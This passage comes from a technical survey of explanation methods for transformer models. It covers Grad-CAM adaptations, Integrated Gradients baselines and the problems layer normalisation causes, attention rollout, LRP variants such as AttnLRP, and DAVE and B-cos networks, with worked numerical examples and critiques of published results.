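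Even the papers examined in depth omit details of their methods. A version of Grad-CAM for classifying lung nodules computes one weight per token instead of one per feature, then adds up the weighted tokens. As written, that sum leaves one number per feature and no image positions, and Wall and colleagues could not tell how it became a heatmap. Descriptions of the pytorch-grad-cam library also differ. Brocki and colleagues write that it takes gradients at the outputs of the final attention layer, while its documentation lists the normalised tokens before that layer. In the last block of a network that classifies from the [CLS] token, patch tokens have a zero gradient at the attention layer's outputs but a usable one at the normalised tokens before it.

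Of the 175 papers, 135 used Grad-CAM only to produce pictures. Another 23 used it as part of their method, for example to choose which patches to mask or to produce a first outline of an object, and 17 used it for quantitative analysis. An unclear description of Grad-CAM is a bigger problem in those 40 papers, because their numerical results may depend on how it was applied.

The percentages describe only this sample, which came from the open archive of the main computer vision conferences, the proceedings of NeurIPS (a machine learning conference) and the journal *IEEE Access*. The sample leaves out most specialist journals, including those in medical imaging, where heatmaps often support claims about reliability. The 2026 count covers only the first months of the year.

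The categories are also broad. Wall and colleagues count Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and other relatives as Grad-CAM, and they count Swin networks, hybrids and image–text models as vision transformers. This matters because citing only the original Grad-CAM paper is a less serious fault for a network with a spatial grid than for one that classifies from [CLS]. They also had to infer some details from incomplete descriptions, and a paper with a vague description may have published precise code. Finally, they checked only whether papers specify their method, so a fully specified map can still be unfaithful.

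### What a paper has to report

Wall and colleagues recommend that authors either describe the adaptation or cite a work that does so completely, and say where they depart from it. Citing the original Grad-CAM paper or a software repository isn't enough. Their recommendations, together with the problems above, suggest this list:

1. **The tensor**, including whether it comes before or after normalisation and before or after the residual addition.
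2. **The block**, or all the blocks and how their maps are combined. pytorch-grad-cam averages the maps when the user lists several layers.
3. **The target score**, including whether it is a logit, a probability, a similarity or a loss, and its sign.
4. **The source of the weights**, such as gradients averaged over patches, the gradient of [CLS], or each entry's own gradient.
5. **The order of sums and ReLUs** across features, heads and words.
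6. **The route to the picture**, including which special tokens were removed, the size of the grid, and the methods of enlargement and rescaling.

All of this fits in two sentences, for example: "We applied Grad-CAM to the output of the first layer normalisation in block 12 of ViT-B/16, using the predicted class's logit as the target and averaging gradients over the 196 patch tokens. We summed over the 768 features, applied a ReLU, arranged the patch scores in a 14 by 14 grid without [CLS], enlarged it by bilinear interpolation and rescaled its values from 0 to 1."

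## How are Integrated Gradients adapted to transformers?

Integrated Gradients need no feature maps, so applying them to a transformer doesn't require choosing a layer, as Grad-CAM does. The formula stays the same because attention, layer normalisation and the feed-forward steps are all differentiable. The input is harder to handle, because a photograph can be faded gradually to black, while text has no intermediate steps between a word such as "good" and no word at all.

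### One number per token

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. The path runs through these embeddings. If token $i$ has the embedding $e_i$ and the baseline embedding $e_i'$, the method gives one attribution for each of their several hundred entries. The usual practice is to add these up:

$$a_i = \sum_j (e_{ij} - e_{ij}') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

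The token totals still add up to $F(e) - F(e')$. Suppose an embedding with two entries changes by $(2, -1)$ and the average slopes are 0.5 and 0.3. The entries receive 1 and −0.3, which sum to 0.7 for the token. Using the length of the vector $(1, -0.3)$ instead would give 1.04, discard the sign and break completeness.

The Integrated Gradients formula leaves several settings to the user. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), an evaluation of attribution methods for text classifiers, tested eight versions, covering every combination of two baselines, two step counts (100 and 1,000), and two target scores (logits and probabilities).

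### What stands for a missing word

Four baselines are common for text:

| Baseline for each token | Argument for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. | It corresponds to no token. |
| [PAD], a filler that evens out text lengths | It is a real entry in the vocabulary. | Models normally ignore it, so its embedding learns no meaning. |
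| [MASK], which hides words during training | The model has learned to treat it as an unknown word. | Many language models have no such token. |
| Average embedding | It favours no particular word. | The model has never received it as an input. |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector as the baseline, for the reason given in the table. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in its Integrated Gradients maps and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause.

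*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) compares [PAD] and [MASK] as baselines for explaining how BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. All three models learned language largely by filling in masked words. One test, comprehensiveness, measures how far the predicted probability falls without the 20% of words that a method ranks highest. Changing the baseline from [PAD] to [MASK] raised the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.251 to 0.445 on DistilBERT, from 0.227 to 0.405 on RoBERTa and from 0.235 to 0.345 on BERT.

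Log-odds, another of his measures, also improved, but the improvement is harder to interpret. Gradient times input has no baseline, yet its log-odds score on BERT changed from −0.454 to −0.263 between the two sets of results. The test itself must have changed too, probably in the token that replaces the removed words. The comprehensiveness results are more convincing because gradient times input scored almost the same on BERT and DistilBERT in both sets.

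Autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the ones before it, usually have no [MASK] token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that they therefore have no trained baseline, since zero vectors and padding are unlike the inputs they were trained on. Its own model is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so [MASK] is a natural baseline. Training covers the two ends of the path but not the mixtures of [MASK] and a word between them, so the paper goes too far in describing the whole path as states the model was trained on.

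### Positions and special tokens

BERT adds a position embedding to each word embedding. If the user interpolates only the word embeddings, the positions stay fixed, and the baseline is a text of the same length without its words. If the user interpolates the sum, the baseline also removes the positions, and each token's attribution combines the effects of the word and its position. Many newer language models encode position inside the attention step, by rotating queries and keys, so interpolating their embeddings doesn't change the positions.

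Special tokens also need a baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps [CLS], [PAD] and the separator [SEP] the same in the baseline as in the input, so their attributions are exactly zero and the words' attributions add up to the whole change in score. This seems sensible for explaining a sentence to a reader, but it can't show whether the model depends on the special tokens.

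### When layer normalisation defeats the step sum

As the previous section noted, doubling a token leaves its normalised version unchanged. The same holds for any positive factor, if we ignore the small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha z) = \mathrm{LN}(z) \quad \text{for every } \alpha > 0$$

BERT normalises the sum of its embeddings before doing anything else. If the path scales that whole sum to zero, the network receives the same normalised tokens at $\alpha = 0.01$ as at $\alpha = 1$. The score changes only at the baseline, where the normalised token is zero before the learned offset is added.

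Take the token $z = (3, 3, 0)$, which normalises to about $(0.71, 0.71, -1.41)$, and let the score be the first entry. The token's attribution should be 0.71. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, about 98% of the score's rise happens in the first 1% of the path. Fifty steps give an estimate of 0.01 with right endpoints, 0.07 with midpoints and 3.17 with the trapezoid rule, which includes the very large slope at the baseline. The completeness check detects the error, but a moderate increase in steps doesn't fix it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the rise steeper.

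The same thing happens to every token, because the model normalises each one separately. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) prove more generally that, for layer normalisation with a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the approximate attributions go to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The sum they use to approximate the integral leaves out the gradient at the baseline.

The result does not apply in three common situations:

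- **Only the word embeddings move.** Let the word be $(3, 0, 0)$ and its position embedding $(0, 3, 0)$. The first normalised entry is −0.71 with the word at zero, 0 at the halfway point and 0.71 at the end. The change is gradual, and ordinary step sums work.
- **The baseline is another token.** The path from [MASK] to a word changes the direction of the vector as well as its length.
- **A residual connection bypasses the normalisation.** In the original vision transformer, the first attention step receives the same normalised tokens at every $\alpha > 0$, but the block adds its output to the unnormalised tokens. That sum does change along the path.

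A black image also differs from a zero token, because the network adds a position vector to every patch. The steep slopes near a zero baseline are still a reason to check convergence carefully.

### Discretized Integrated Gradients

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that points on the straight line match no word, so the model's slopes there may be unreliable. Their method bends the path towards real words. It starts at the input word and works back towards the baseline in $m$ steps:

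1. List the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as an anchor. The "greedy" version takes the neighbour that needs the smallest correction in step 3, and the "max-count" version takes the one with the most entries already between the word's and the baseline's.
3. Correct any entry of the anchor outside that range by placing it $1/m$ of the way from the word to the baseline.
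4. Record the corrected point and repeat from the anchor.

For example, let the baseline be $(0, 0)$, the word $(4, 2)$, the anchor $(3, 5)$ and $m = 10$. The anchor's 3 lies between 0 and 4, so it stays, but its 5 lies outside the range from 0 to 2 and becomes 1.8. The path then passes through $(3, 1.8)$. Each attribution is the sum of the slopes along this path, weighted by the distance between neighbouring points.

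Sanyal and Ren reported that, with [PAD] as the baseline, the method beat Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For DistilBERT on the SST2 dataset, the log-odds score, where lower is better, improved from −0.950 to −1.259, and the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.227.

It is less clear that closeness to real words caused the improvement. When Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the whole vocabulary, DistilBERT's log-odds on the IMDB film reviews was −0.834, compared with −0.878 for their best version and −0.446 for Integrated Gradients. Random anchors gave about 90% of the gain. Inserting extra points between the existing ones approximated the integral more accurately, reducing the completeness error from 4.9% to 1.9%, but worsened log-odds from −1.259 to −1.181. A human study also favoured the method, but people ranked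 how well the highlighted words justified a prediction, which tests plausibility.

In Enguehard's comparison, ordinary Integrated Gradients with [MASK] as the baseline had better log-odds than the discretized version in all nine combinations, which further weakens the case for discretizing. For these models, the choice of baseline mattered more than keeping the path near real words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) still develops the discretized approach. It places evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for words close to each.

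### Sequential Integrated Gradients

Enguehard's own concern is that interpolating every word at once can change the meaning of the whole sentence. His method moves one word at a time and leaves the others intact. For word $i$, the baseline $\bar{x}^i$ is the original sentence with that word replaced by [MASK]:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

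The method adds up the entries for each word and rescales the results across the sentence. Completeness now holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

The right-hand side is the drop in score when [MASK] replaces the word. Calculating the integral exactly therefore ranks the words in the same order as masking each one in turn. Masking takes one forward pass per word and no gradients. The integral adds information only about individual embedding entries.

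The word totals no longer add up to the effect of masking everything. For the score $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, each word receives 1 before rescaling, although the total change is 1. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, each receives 0, because the other word is enough to keep the score at 1. The same could happen in a review that contains both "great" and "wonderful". Enguehard also states that the method can break symmetry, but his two-word example doesn't establish this, because masking either word has the same effect if the words are equal and the function treats both positions alike.

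In the experiments, the method usually beat Integrated Gradients with the same [MASK] baseline. On BERT, log-odds improved from −0.981 to −1.19 for SST2 and from −1.58 to −2.12 for IMDB. Exceptions included RoBERTa on IMDB, where comprehensiveness fell from 0.441 to 0.404. The tests favour the method somewhat, since they also measure what happens when words are removed from an otherwise intact sentence.

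For a sentence of $N$ words, the integral takes $N$ times as long to compute as in the ordinary method. Ten steps per word still gave better results on SST2 than 250 steps of the ordinary method, with about the same amount of computation for an average sentence of 25 words. But explaining BERT's predictions on 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days on one graphics processor, or 3.6 minutes per review.

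### Patches and pixels

For a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients can run on the pixels, with the same image baselines as before. The maps often show the outline of the patch grid. If the network turns patch $p_i$ into the token $Wp_i$ plus a position vector, the gradient at the pixels is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i} = W^\top \frac{\partial F}{\partial u_i}$$

where $u_i$ is the token. Two neighbouring pixels on either side of a patch boundary therefore get their gradients from different tokens, and the values can jump at the boundary. The same matrix $W^\top$ also shapes the pattern inside every patch. Averaging along the path doesn't remove either effect, because every gradient on the path passes through this matrix.

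Adding up the pixel attributions within each patch gives 196 numbers instead. Because the map from pixels to tokens is linear, these sums equal the attributions of the patch tokens along the same path. Completeness still holds, and the picture no longer suggests detail finer than a patch.

A transformer can also run with some patch tokens left out, which removes those patches without filling them with a colour. Mehri and colleagues do this in their deletion tests. Leaving tokens out doesn't provide a baseline for Integrated Gradients, which need a continuous path from the baseline to the actual input.

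### LibraGrad and unbalanced gradients

Many methods multiply a single gradient by an activation, and Mehri and colleagues trace their failures on transformers to steps in the network that multiply or divide one part of the signal by another. In a ReLU network, gradient times input plus the corresponding bias terms equals the output almost everywhere, but this doesn't hold in a transformer.

Their example is $f(a, c) = a^2 + c$, where $c$ represents a residual connection. At $a = 3$ and $c = 9$, each term contributes 9, but gradient times input assigns 18 to $a^2$ and 9 to $c$. The method counts a product of two terms that depend on the input twice, a quotient of two such terms as zero, and layer normalisation as nearly zero. When such branches run in parallel, it divides the credit between them incorrectly.

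LibraGrad leaves the network's output unchanged and alters the backward pass:

| Step | Correction |
|---|---|
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| Layer normalisation | Treat the standard deviation as a constant |
| Smooth activation functions such as GELU | Treat the factor that multiplies the input as a constant |
| Products of two feed-forward branches | Halve the gradient through each branch |

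After these changes, the gradient and bias terms add up to the output. In tests on seven vision transformers, the average completeness error of FullGrad, a method that includes bias terms, fell from 11.0 to 0.0.

The deletion results below are averages over the same seven networks. Higher numbers mean that accuracy fell faster when the most important patches went first, and random ordering scores 25.4. A plus sign marks versions that combine several layers:

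| Method | Ordinary gradients | With LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| HiResCAM | 34.2 | 50.6 |
| Grad-CAM+ | 39.8 | 46.7 |
| XGrad-CAM+ | 41.3 | 57.9 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 |

The correction for layer normalisation mattered most. On the network EVA2-S, FullGrad+ scored 71.7 with all corrections, 65.2 without the one for attention and 49.9 without the one for layer normalisation. Mehri and colleagues slightly overstate the improvement when they call it universal, because on a set of X-ray images the correction lowered the score for gradient times input from 25.5 to 21.6.

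Integrated Gradients scored 32.1 in the same comparison. The imbalance in the example does not explain this, because the exact integral gives $a^2$ and $c$ their correct shares of 9 each. Numerical error probably contributed, since Mehri and colleagues used 50 steps and their attributions missed completeness by 6.2 on average. More steps may not be enough, because when Myana and colleagues used 200 steps on ViT-Base, Integrated Gradients had an insertion score of only 0.535, compared with 0.692 for IDGI.

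The corrections that give LibraGrad its advantage also produce gradients that differ from the slopes of the network's actual function and depend on how the network carries out its computation. Because LibraGrad treats attention weights as constants, a token gets no credit for redirecting attention. Myana and colleagues caution that modified backward passes need careful interpretation, but note that LibraGrad could supply the gradients for their own method.

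### Integrating over activations inside the network

The features need not be inputs at all. Lundstrom and colleagues describe conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced in 2018 to measure how much of an attribution flows through an internal unit $y$. As the input moves from baseline to final value, the unit follows a path of its own:

$$C_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\, \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

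If the score depends on the input only through one layer, the conductances of that layer's units add up to the change in score.

Attention weights can serve as features too. Hao, Dong and colleagues did this in *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020), which scales the attention matrix $A^h$ of each head from zero to its actual value:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(A^h) = A^h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A^h}\, d\alpha$$

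Applying Integrated Gradients to attention weights gives attribution scores to connections between tokens, for example from "not" to "good". The baseline is unnatural because its rows don't sum to one, as the rows of a real attention matrix always do.

Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models use a related method to find circuits, small sets of connections that account for a behaviour. They compare a clean prompt, such as "The capital of France is", with a corrupted one, such as "The capital of Italy is". The direct way to test a connection is to replace its signal with the value from the corrupted prompt and record the change in score. A language model can have tens of thousands of connections, and each needs its own run.

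EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates all these effects together. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, it computes

$$(z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_v$ is the input to $v$, $e$ and $e'$ are the prompts' embeddings, and $L$ measures the behaviour. An earlier method, edge attribution patching, used only the gradient at the clean prompt, which can be near zero because of saturation. Averaging gradients between the prompts addresses this. The baseline is the corrupted prompt, which is a real sentence. The scores do not satisfy completeness, because successive connections can carry the same effect and each receive credit for it.

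The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) compared methods for finding circuits across several models and tasks. Attribution methods and methods that train a mask over the connections did best, and EAP-IG was among the strongest attribution methods. This is good evidence that averaged gradients help to rank connections, but the benchmark doesn't test attribution maps over words or pixels.

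### Results on large language models

Papers disagree about how well Integrated Gradients works for input attribution in large language models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to decide how to adjust a model's activations, found it the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, on both text-only models and models that also take images. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients produced worse attributions than the paper's own single-gradient method. In the paper's example, Integrated Gradients gave too much credit to early tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia", while taking about 20 times as much computation.

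*Jacobian Scopes* offers two explanations. The first is that language models direct much of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever they are, a pattern called an attention sink. The second is that gradients are large near the baseline, so the least natural part of the path dominates the integral. This is consistent with layer normalisation, whose gradients grow as its input shrinks. The disagreement may reflect the choice of baseline and model as much as the method.

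The number of integration steps varies widely between studies. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500. The completeness gap levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models. Qwen required more steps, so the study used 1,000 for it.

By contrast, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used five integration steps, with the average token of the reasoning chain as the baseline. The goal was to find the smallest core of reasoning steps in the chain, and Integrated Gradients produced slightly smaller cores than plain gradients. The paper concludes that the gain was too small to justify the extra computation. Five integration steps may be far too few for the integral to converge, so this result is only weak evidence about the exact method.

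### Answers of more than one token

A classifier gives one score, but a language model may write hundreds of tokens. One possible target is the log probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the answer's own tokens stay fixed, linearity means attributing this total gives the same prompt attributions as explaining each token separately and adding the results. With 500 steps and a 200-token answer, attributing the total takes 500 backward passes instead of 100,000.

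Both calculations miss influence that passes through the answer itself. Suppose the prompt asks for the price of three tickets at £12 each, and the model writes "3 × 12 = 36, so the answer is 36". The last "36" may depend mostly on the first one, but the gradient stops at the first "36" because the model chose that token from a list and then read it back as a new input. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces these links with CAGE, a method that attributes each generated token to everything before it, then combines the influence along all routes back to the prompt. If the final token is attributed 20% directly to the price and 80% to the earlier "36", which is itself attributed 90% to the price, the price's total share is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$.

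Such a graph needs a separate attribution for every generated token, so Integrated Gradients again requires the 100,000 backward passes. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) avoids this by explaining only the final answer. It computes Integrated Gradients for the reasoning tokens, usually from a padding baseline, and groups the tokens into segments. Its measure of strength also counts negative attributions, on the grounds that a token that lowers the probability of the correct answer is still important.

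The indirect routes can matter a great deal for images. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that reason in words about a picture. In one example, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct attribution, 51st along the single strongest route and 2nd when they combined all routes. They measure each link from attention weights and the values that attention passes on, which takes much less computation than integrating gradients for every token. They compared their method with seven others, but not with Integrated Gradients.

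## How do explanations built for a specific architecture work?

A transformer's attention weights resemble an explanation because they show how much each token draws on every other token. The simplest architecture-specific methods use these weights alone. Later methods add gradients or change the backward pass. Some researchers instead train new networks whose predictions divide exactly into separate contributions.

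### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020) point out in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that attention weights in a deep layer are hard to interpret because each token there already carries information from many others. A high weight on the fifth token therefore doesn't mean that the network is using the fifth word. In their six-layer transformer, which predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, the weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

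Attention rollout traces the weights back to the input:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in a block to get one matrix $W$.
2. Average $W$ with the identity matrix, $A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$. The identity stands for the residual connection, which passes each token on unchanged.
3. Multiply these matrices together, from the last block back to the first.
4. Take the row of the token from which the network reads its prediction, usually [CLS].

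Suppose there are two tokens and two blocks, and both blocks have the same attention matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of $A \times A$ is

$$(0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.1,\;\; 0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.9) = (0.66,\; 0.34)$$

so rollout assigns 66% of what the first token ends up with to the first token itself and 34% to the second. Each product in the sum is one route through the network.

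Rollout doesn't take the class into account, so for the photograph of the dog and the cat, it would give the same map for "boxer" and "tiger cat". It also ignores the value vectors. If the second token's value were zero in both blocks, it would pass nothing on, but rollout would still give it 34%. Rollout leaves out the feed-forward networks (MLPs) too, and it always counts the residual connection as half, even where the attention step adds only a very short vector to a long one. All the weights are positive, so rollout can't separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

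The rows of the result sum to one, but this is not completeness, because the calculation doesn't use the target score. The main evidence for rollout is empirical. In the verb experiment, the last layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out each word, and rollout raised this to 0.71. On a sentiment classifier, the improvement was tiny, and neither raw attention nor rollout had a correlation above 0.13 with the gradients.

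Abnar and Zuidema tested only transformers in which every token can attend to every other. In most language models, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, which shifts rollout's scores towards the start of the text. For example, if the second of two tokens divides its attention equally between them in every block, its row in $A$ is $(0.25, 0.75)$, and the weight rollout gives the token itself is multiplied by 0.75 with each further block. After 12 blocks, that weight is 3% and the first token's is 97%, whatever the two words are. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for how many tokens each position can attend to before using the method on such models.

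Their second method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the largest flow from a deep token back to each input token. The smallest weight along a route limits its flow, so a route with weights 0.8 and 0.2 can carry 0.2, whereas rollout would multiply them to get 0.16. They estimate that its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout, which makes attention flow slow for images.

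### Making the map depend on the class

Chefer and colleagues keep the multiplication of matrices across blocks but change what goes into each matrix. For every head $h$ they compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention matrix, $\nabla A^h$, and the relevance $R^h$ that a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) assigns to each attention weight. The matrix for a block with $H$ heads is

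$$\bar{A} = I + \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \max\big(0,\; \nabla A^h \odot R^h\big)$$

The map is again the [CLS] row of the product over all blocks. Both $\nabla A^h$ and $R^h$ are computed from the chosen class, so the map depends on that class. The maximum is meant to remove negative contributions, but it keeps an attention weight whose gradient and relevance are both negative, because their product is positive.

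LRP is meant to be conservative: the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. Multiplication breaks this because the basic rule credits each factor with the whole product. This is the same double counting that LibraGrad, described in the previous section, corrects. Addition keeps the total but can produce very large relevances. If a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999, the output is 1, but the two branches receive relevances of 1,000 and −999.

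Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two sides to add up to the original total, with each side's share proportional to the absolute value of its sum. The two factors of a product then get half each. In the residual example, the two branches get about 0.5 each. These numbers are stable and have the right total, but a branch that lowered the output now has positive relevance.

Even with this correction, conservation holds only for the relevance $R$. The final map doesn't sum to the class score, because adding the identity, removing negative values and multiplying the matrices all change the total.

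### How AttnLRP propagates relevance

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, do without the product of attention matrices and send relevance backwards through every layer to the input. In a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, they keep LRP's usual division in proportion to what each input added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ has the same sign as $z_j$ and keeps the denominator away from zero. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which uses the AttnLRP rules to reduce false statements by models that take images and text, lists this as the first extension that transformers need.

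An attention head needs three more rules, one for each of its steps. They apply in reverse order:

1. **Weighted sum of the values.** Half of the relevance of each product $a_i v_i$ goes to the attention weight and half to the value.
2. **Softmax.** A linear approximation at the current input passes relevance from the attention weights to the comparison scores $Z$ that the softmax received.
3. **Comparison of queries and keys.** Each score is itself a sum of products, so half of its relevance goes to the query and half to the key.

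Nishankar and colleagues give the softmax rule as a formula with derivatives. Inserting the derivatives of the softmax turns it, for one row of the matrix, into

$$R_{Z_j} = Z_j \Big( R_{A_j} - A_j \sum_k R_{A_k} \Big)$$

For example, a head might attend to two tokens with weights 0.8 and 0.2, computed from comparison scores of 1.39 and 0. The tokens' values are 5 and 0, so the output is 4, and we set its relevance to 4 as well. The whole output comes from the first token's weight times its value, so that weight and value get a relevance of 2 each. The softmax rule then gives the first comparison score $1.39 \times (2 - 0.8 \times 2) = 0.55$ and the second one zero. The query and the first key split the 0.55 equally, getting 0.28 each.

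The value, the query and the key therefore receive 2.55 of the original 4. The other 1.45 belongs to the constant term of the linear approximation, which the rule does not assign to any token. As Nishankar and colleagues note, relevance is conserved at the two products but in general not at the softmax, so the attributions for the input need not add up to the logit.

An earlier set of rules, from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), avoids this loss by treating the attention weights as constants, which leaves an ordinary weighted sum of the values. In the example, the first value gets all 4. The rules also treat the divisor in layer normalisation as a constant, because the paper found that this layer breaks conservation particularly badly.

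*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) calls this version CP-LRP and compares it with AttnLRP. With CP-LRP, as with LibraGrad, a token gets no credit for redirecting attention. If the word "not" acts mainly by changing what other words attend to, CP-LRP will underrate it. AttnLRP gives that credit, but its totals are incomplete, and its equal split at each product is a convention; another author could choose a different one.

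AttnLRP can be run as a modified form of gradient times input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that its softmax rule is already plain gradient times input, so a programmer only has to modify the gradient at products, normalisation layers and activation functions, then multiply by the input. This takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with 50 or more of each for Integrated Gradients. The same backward pass also gives relevances for units inside the network, which *AttnLRP* (2024) presents as one of its main advances.

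Like other forms of LRP, the method depends on how a network computes its output, so it lacks implementation invariance. It also needs a rule for every kind of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) points out that software usually stores one rule per module, such as a convolution or an attention layer, and that people can invent any number of modules. It proposes DynamicLRP, which defines rules for elementary operations instead, so any module built from those operations is covered automatically. This removes the programming work for each new architecture, but someone still has to decide, for example, how to divide a product's relevance among its factors.

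### LeGrad

*LeGrad* (2024) uses the gradient of the target score with respect to the attention maps and sums the results across layers. It needs no LRP rules, and it doesn't require a [CLS] token because it works with several ways of combining the final tokens.

As the section on Grad-CAM for transformers showed, the gradient for one attention weight is the effect of the patch's value on the score, and doesn't include the weight itself. A patch that receives almost no attention can therefore be bright in a LeGrad map, because attending to it more would raise the score. The map gives one number per patch for how sensitive the score is to attention on that patch, and these numbers aren't guaranteed to add up to any particular total.

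### DAVE

Wróbel and colleagues published DAVE in February 2026 to get maps of single pixels from vision transformers without the grid patterns that usually spoil them. They start from the fact that the layers of a transformer multiply their input by something that itself depends on the input. Attention multiplies the tokens by the attention matrix, layer normalisation divides each token by its own standard deviation, and the activation function GELU multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1. Every layer then has the form

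$$F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$$

where $L(X)$ is the transformation applied to this particular input and $B$ is a bias. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has two parts:

$$\text{derivative} = L(X) + (\text{change in } L(X))\, X$$

In the earlier example of $a^2$ at $a = 3$, the derivative is 6, so gradient times input gives 18. If we read $a^2$ as $a$ multiplied by $a$, the transformation is 3, and multiplying it by the input gives the actual output of 9.

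DAVE discards the second part, which can greatly magnify small changes in the input, and combines the first parts of all layers into a single matrix for the whole network. Applying this matrix to the image gives the exact logit, apart from the biases' contribution. In software, the forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats each $L(X)$ as a constant. LibraGrad's corrections for attention, normalisation and GELU also remove the second part.

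However, the split isn't unique. The product $x_1 x_2$ can be read as $x_2$ acting on $x_1$ or as $x_1$ acting on $x_2$, and whichever factor is treated as the input gets all the credit. DAVE always treats the attention weights as the transformation, so here too, redirecting attention gets no credit.

The second stage is an average over altered copies of the image:

$$\mathrm{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\, \epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X + \epsilon))\big)\Big] \odot X$$

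Here $W$ is the network's combined matrix for the target class, laid out as an image, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The transformation $\tau$ rotates the picture by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its size and, half the time, mirrors it. After each run the software reverses $\tau$, so the object's pixels line up again. The patch borders stayed fixed while the picture moved, so the reversal puts them in a different place each time and they largely average out.

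For ordinary transformers, Wróbel and colleagues mix varying amounts of noise into the image. At the strongest setting, the network receives $0.5X + 0.87\epsilon$, which is more noise than image if the pixel values have a variance of about one. They use 50 samples, each with one forward and one backward pass, and found no improvement with more.

The explanation reproduces the logit exactly only before this averaging. The finished map combines matrices from 50 altered pictures with the pixels of the original, so its values need not add up to the score. Wróbel and colleagues accept that the grid patterns contribute to the model's behaviour, but remove them because they hardly differ between images and so explain little about any one prediction. That is a good reason for removing them if the aim is to see which parts of an animal mattered, but a weaker one if the aim is to account for everything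 that affected the score. The final multiplication by $X$ also gives zero to any pixel that is zero after preprocessing, the same problem Integrated Gradients has with a zero baseline.

### B-cos networks

DAVE extracts an input-dependent matrix from a network that nobody trained to have a readable one. Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changes the network so that training itself makes the matrix readable. An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length one, written $\hat{w}$, and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between weights and input:

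$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \;\times\; |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

With $B = 1$, this is an ordinary linear unit. For $B = 2$, let the input be $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. A unit with weights $(0.6, 0.8)$ points in the same direction as the input, so its cosine is 1 and its output is 5. A unit with weights $(1, 0)$ has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.6, so its output is 1.8. A larger $B$ further reduces the output of poorly aligned units.

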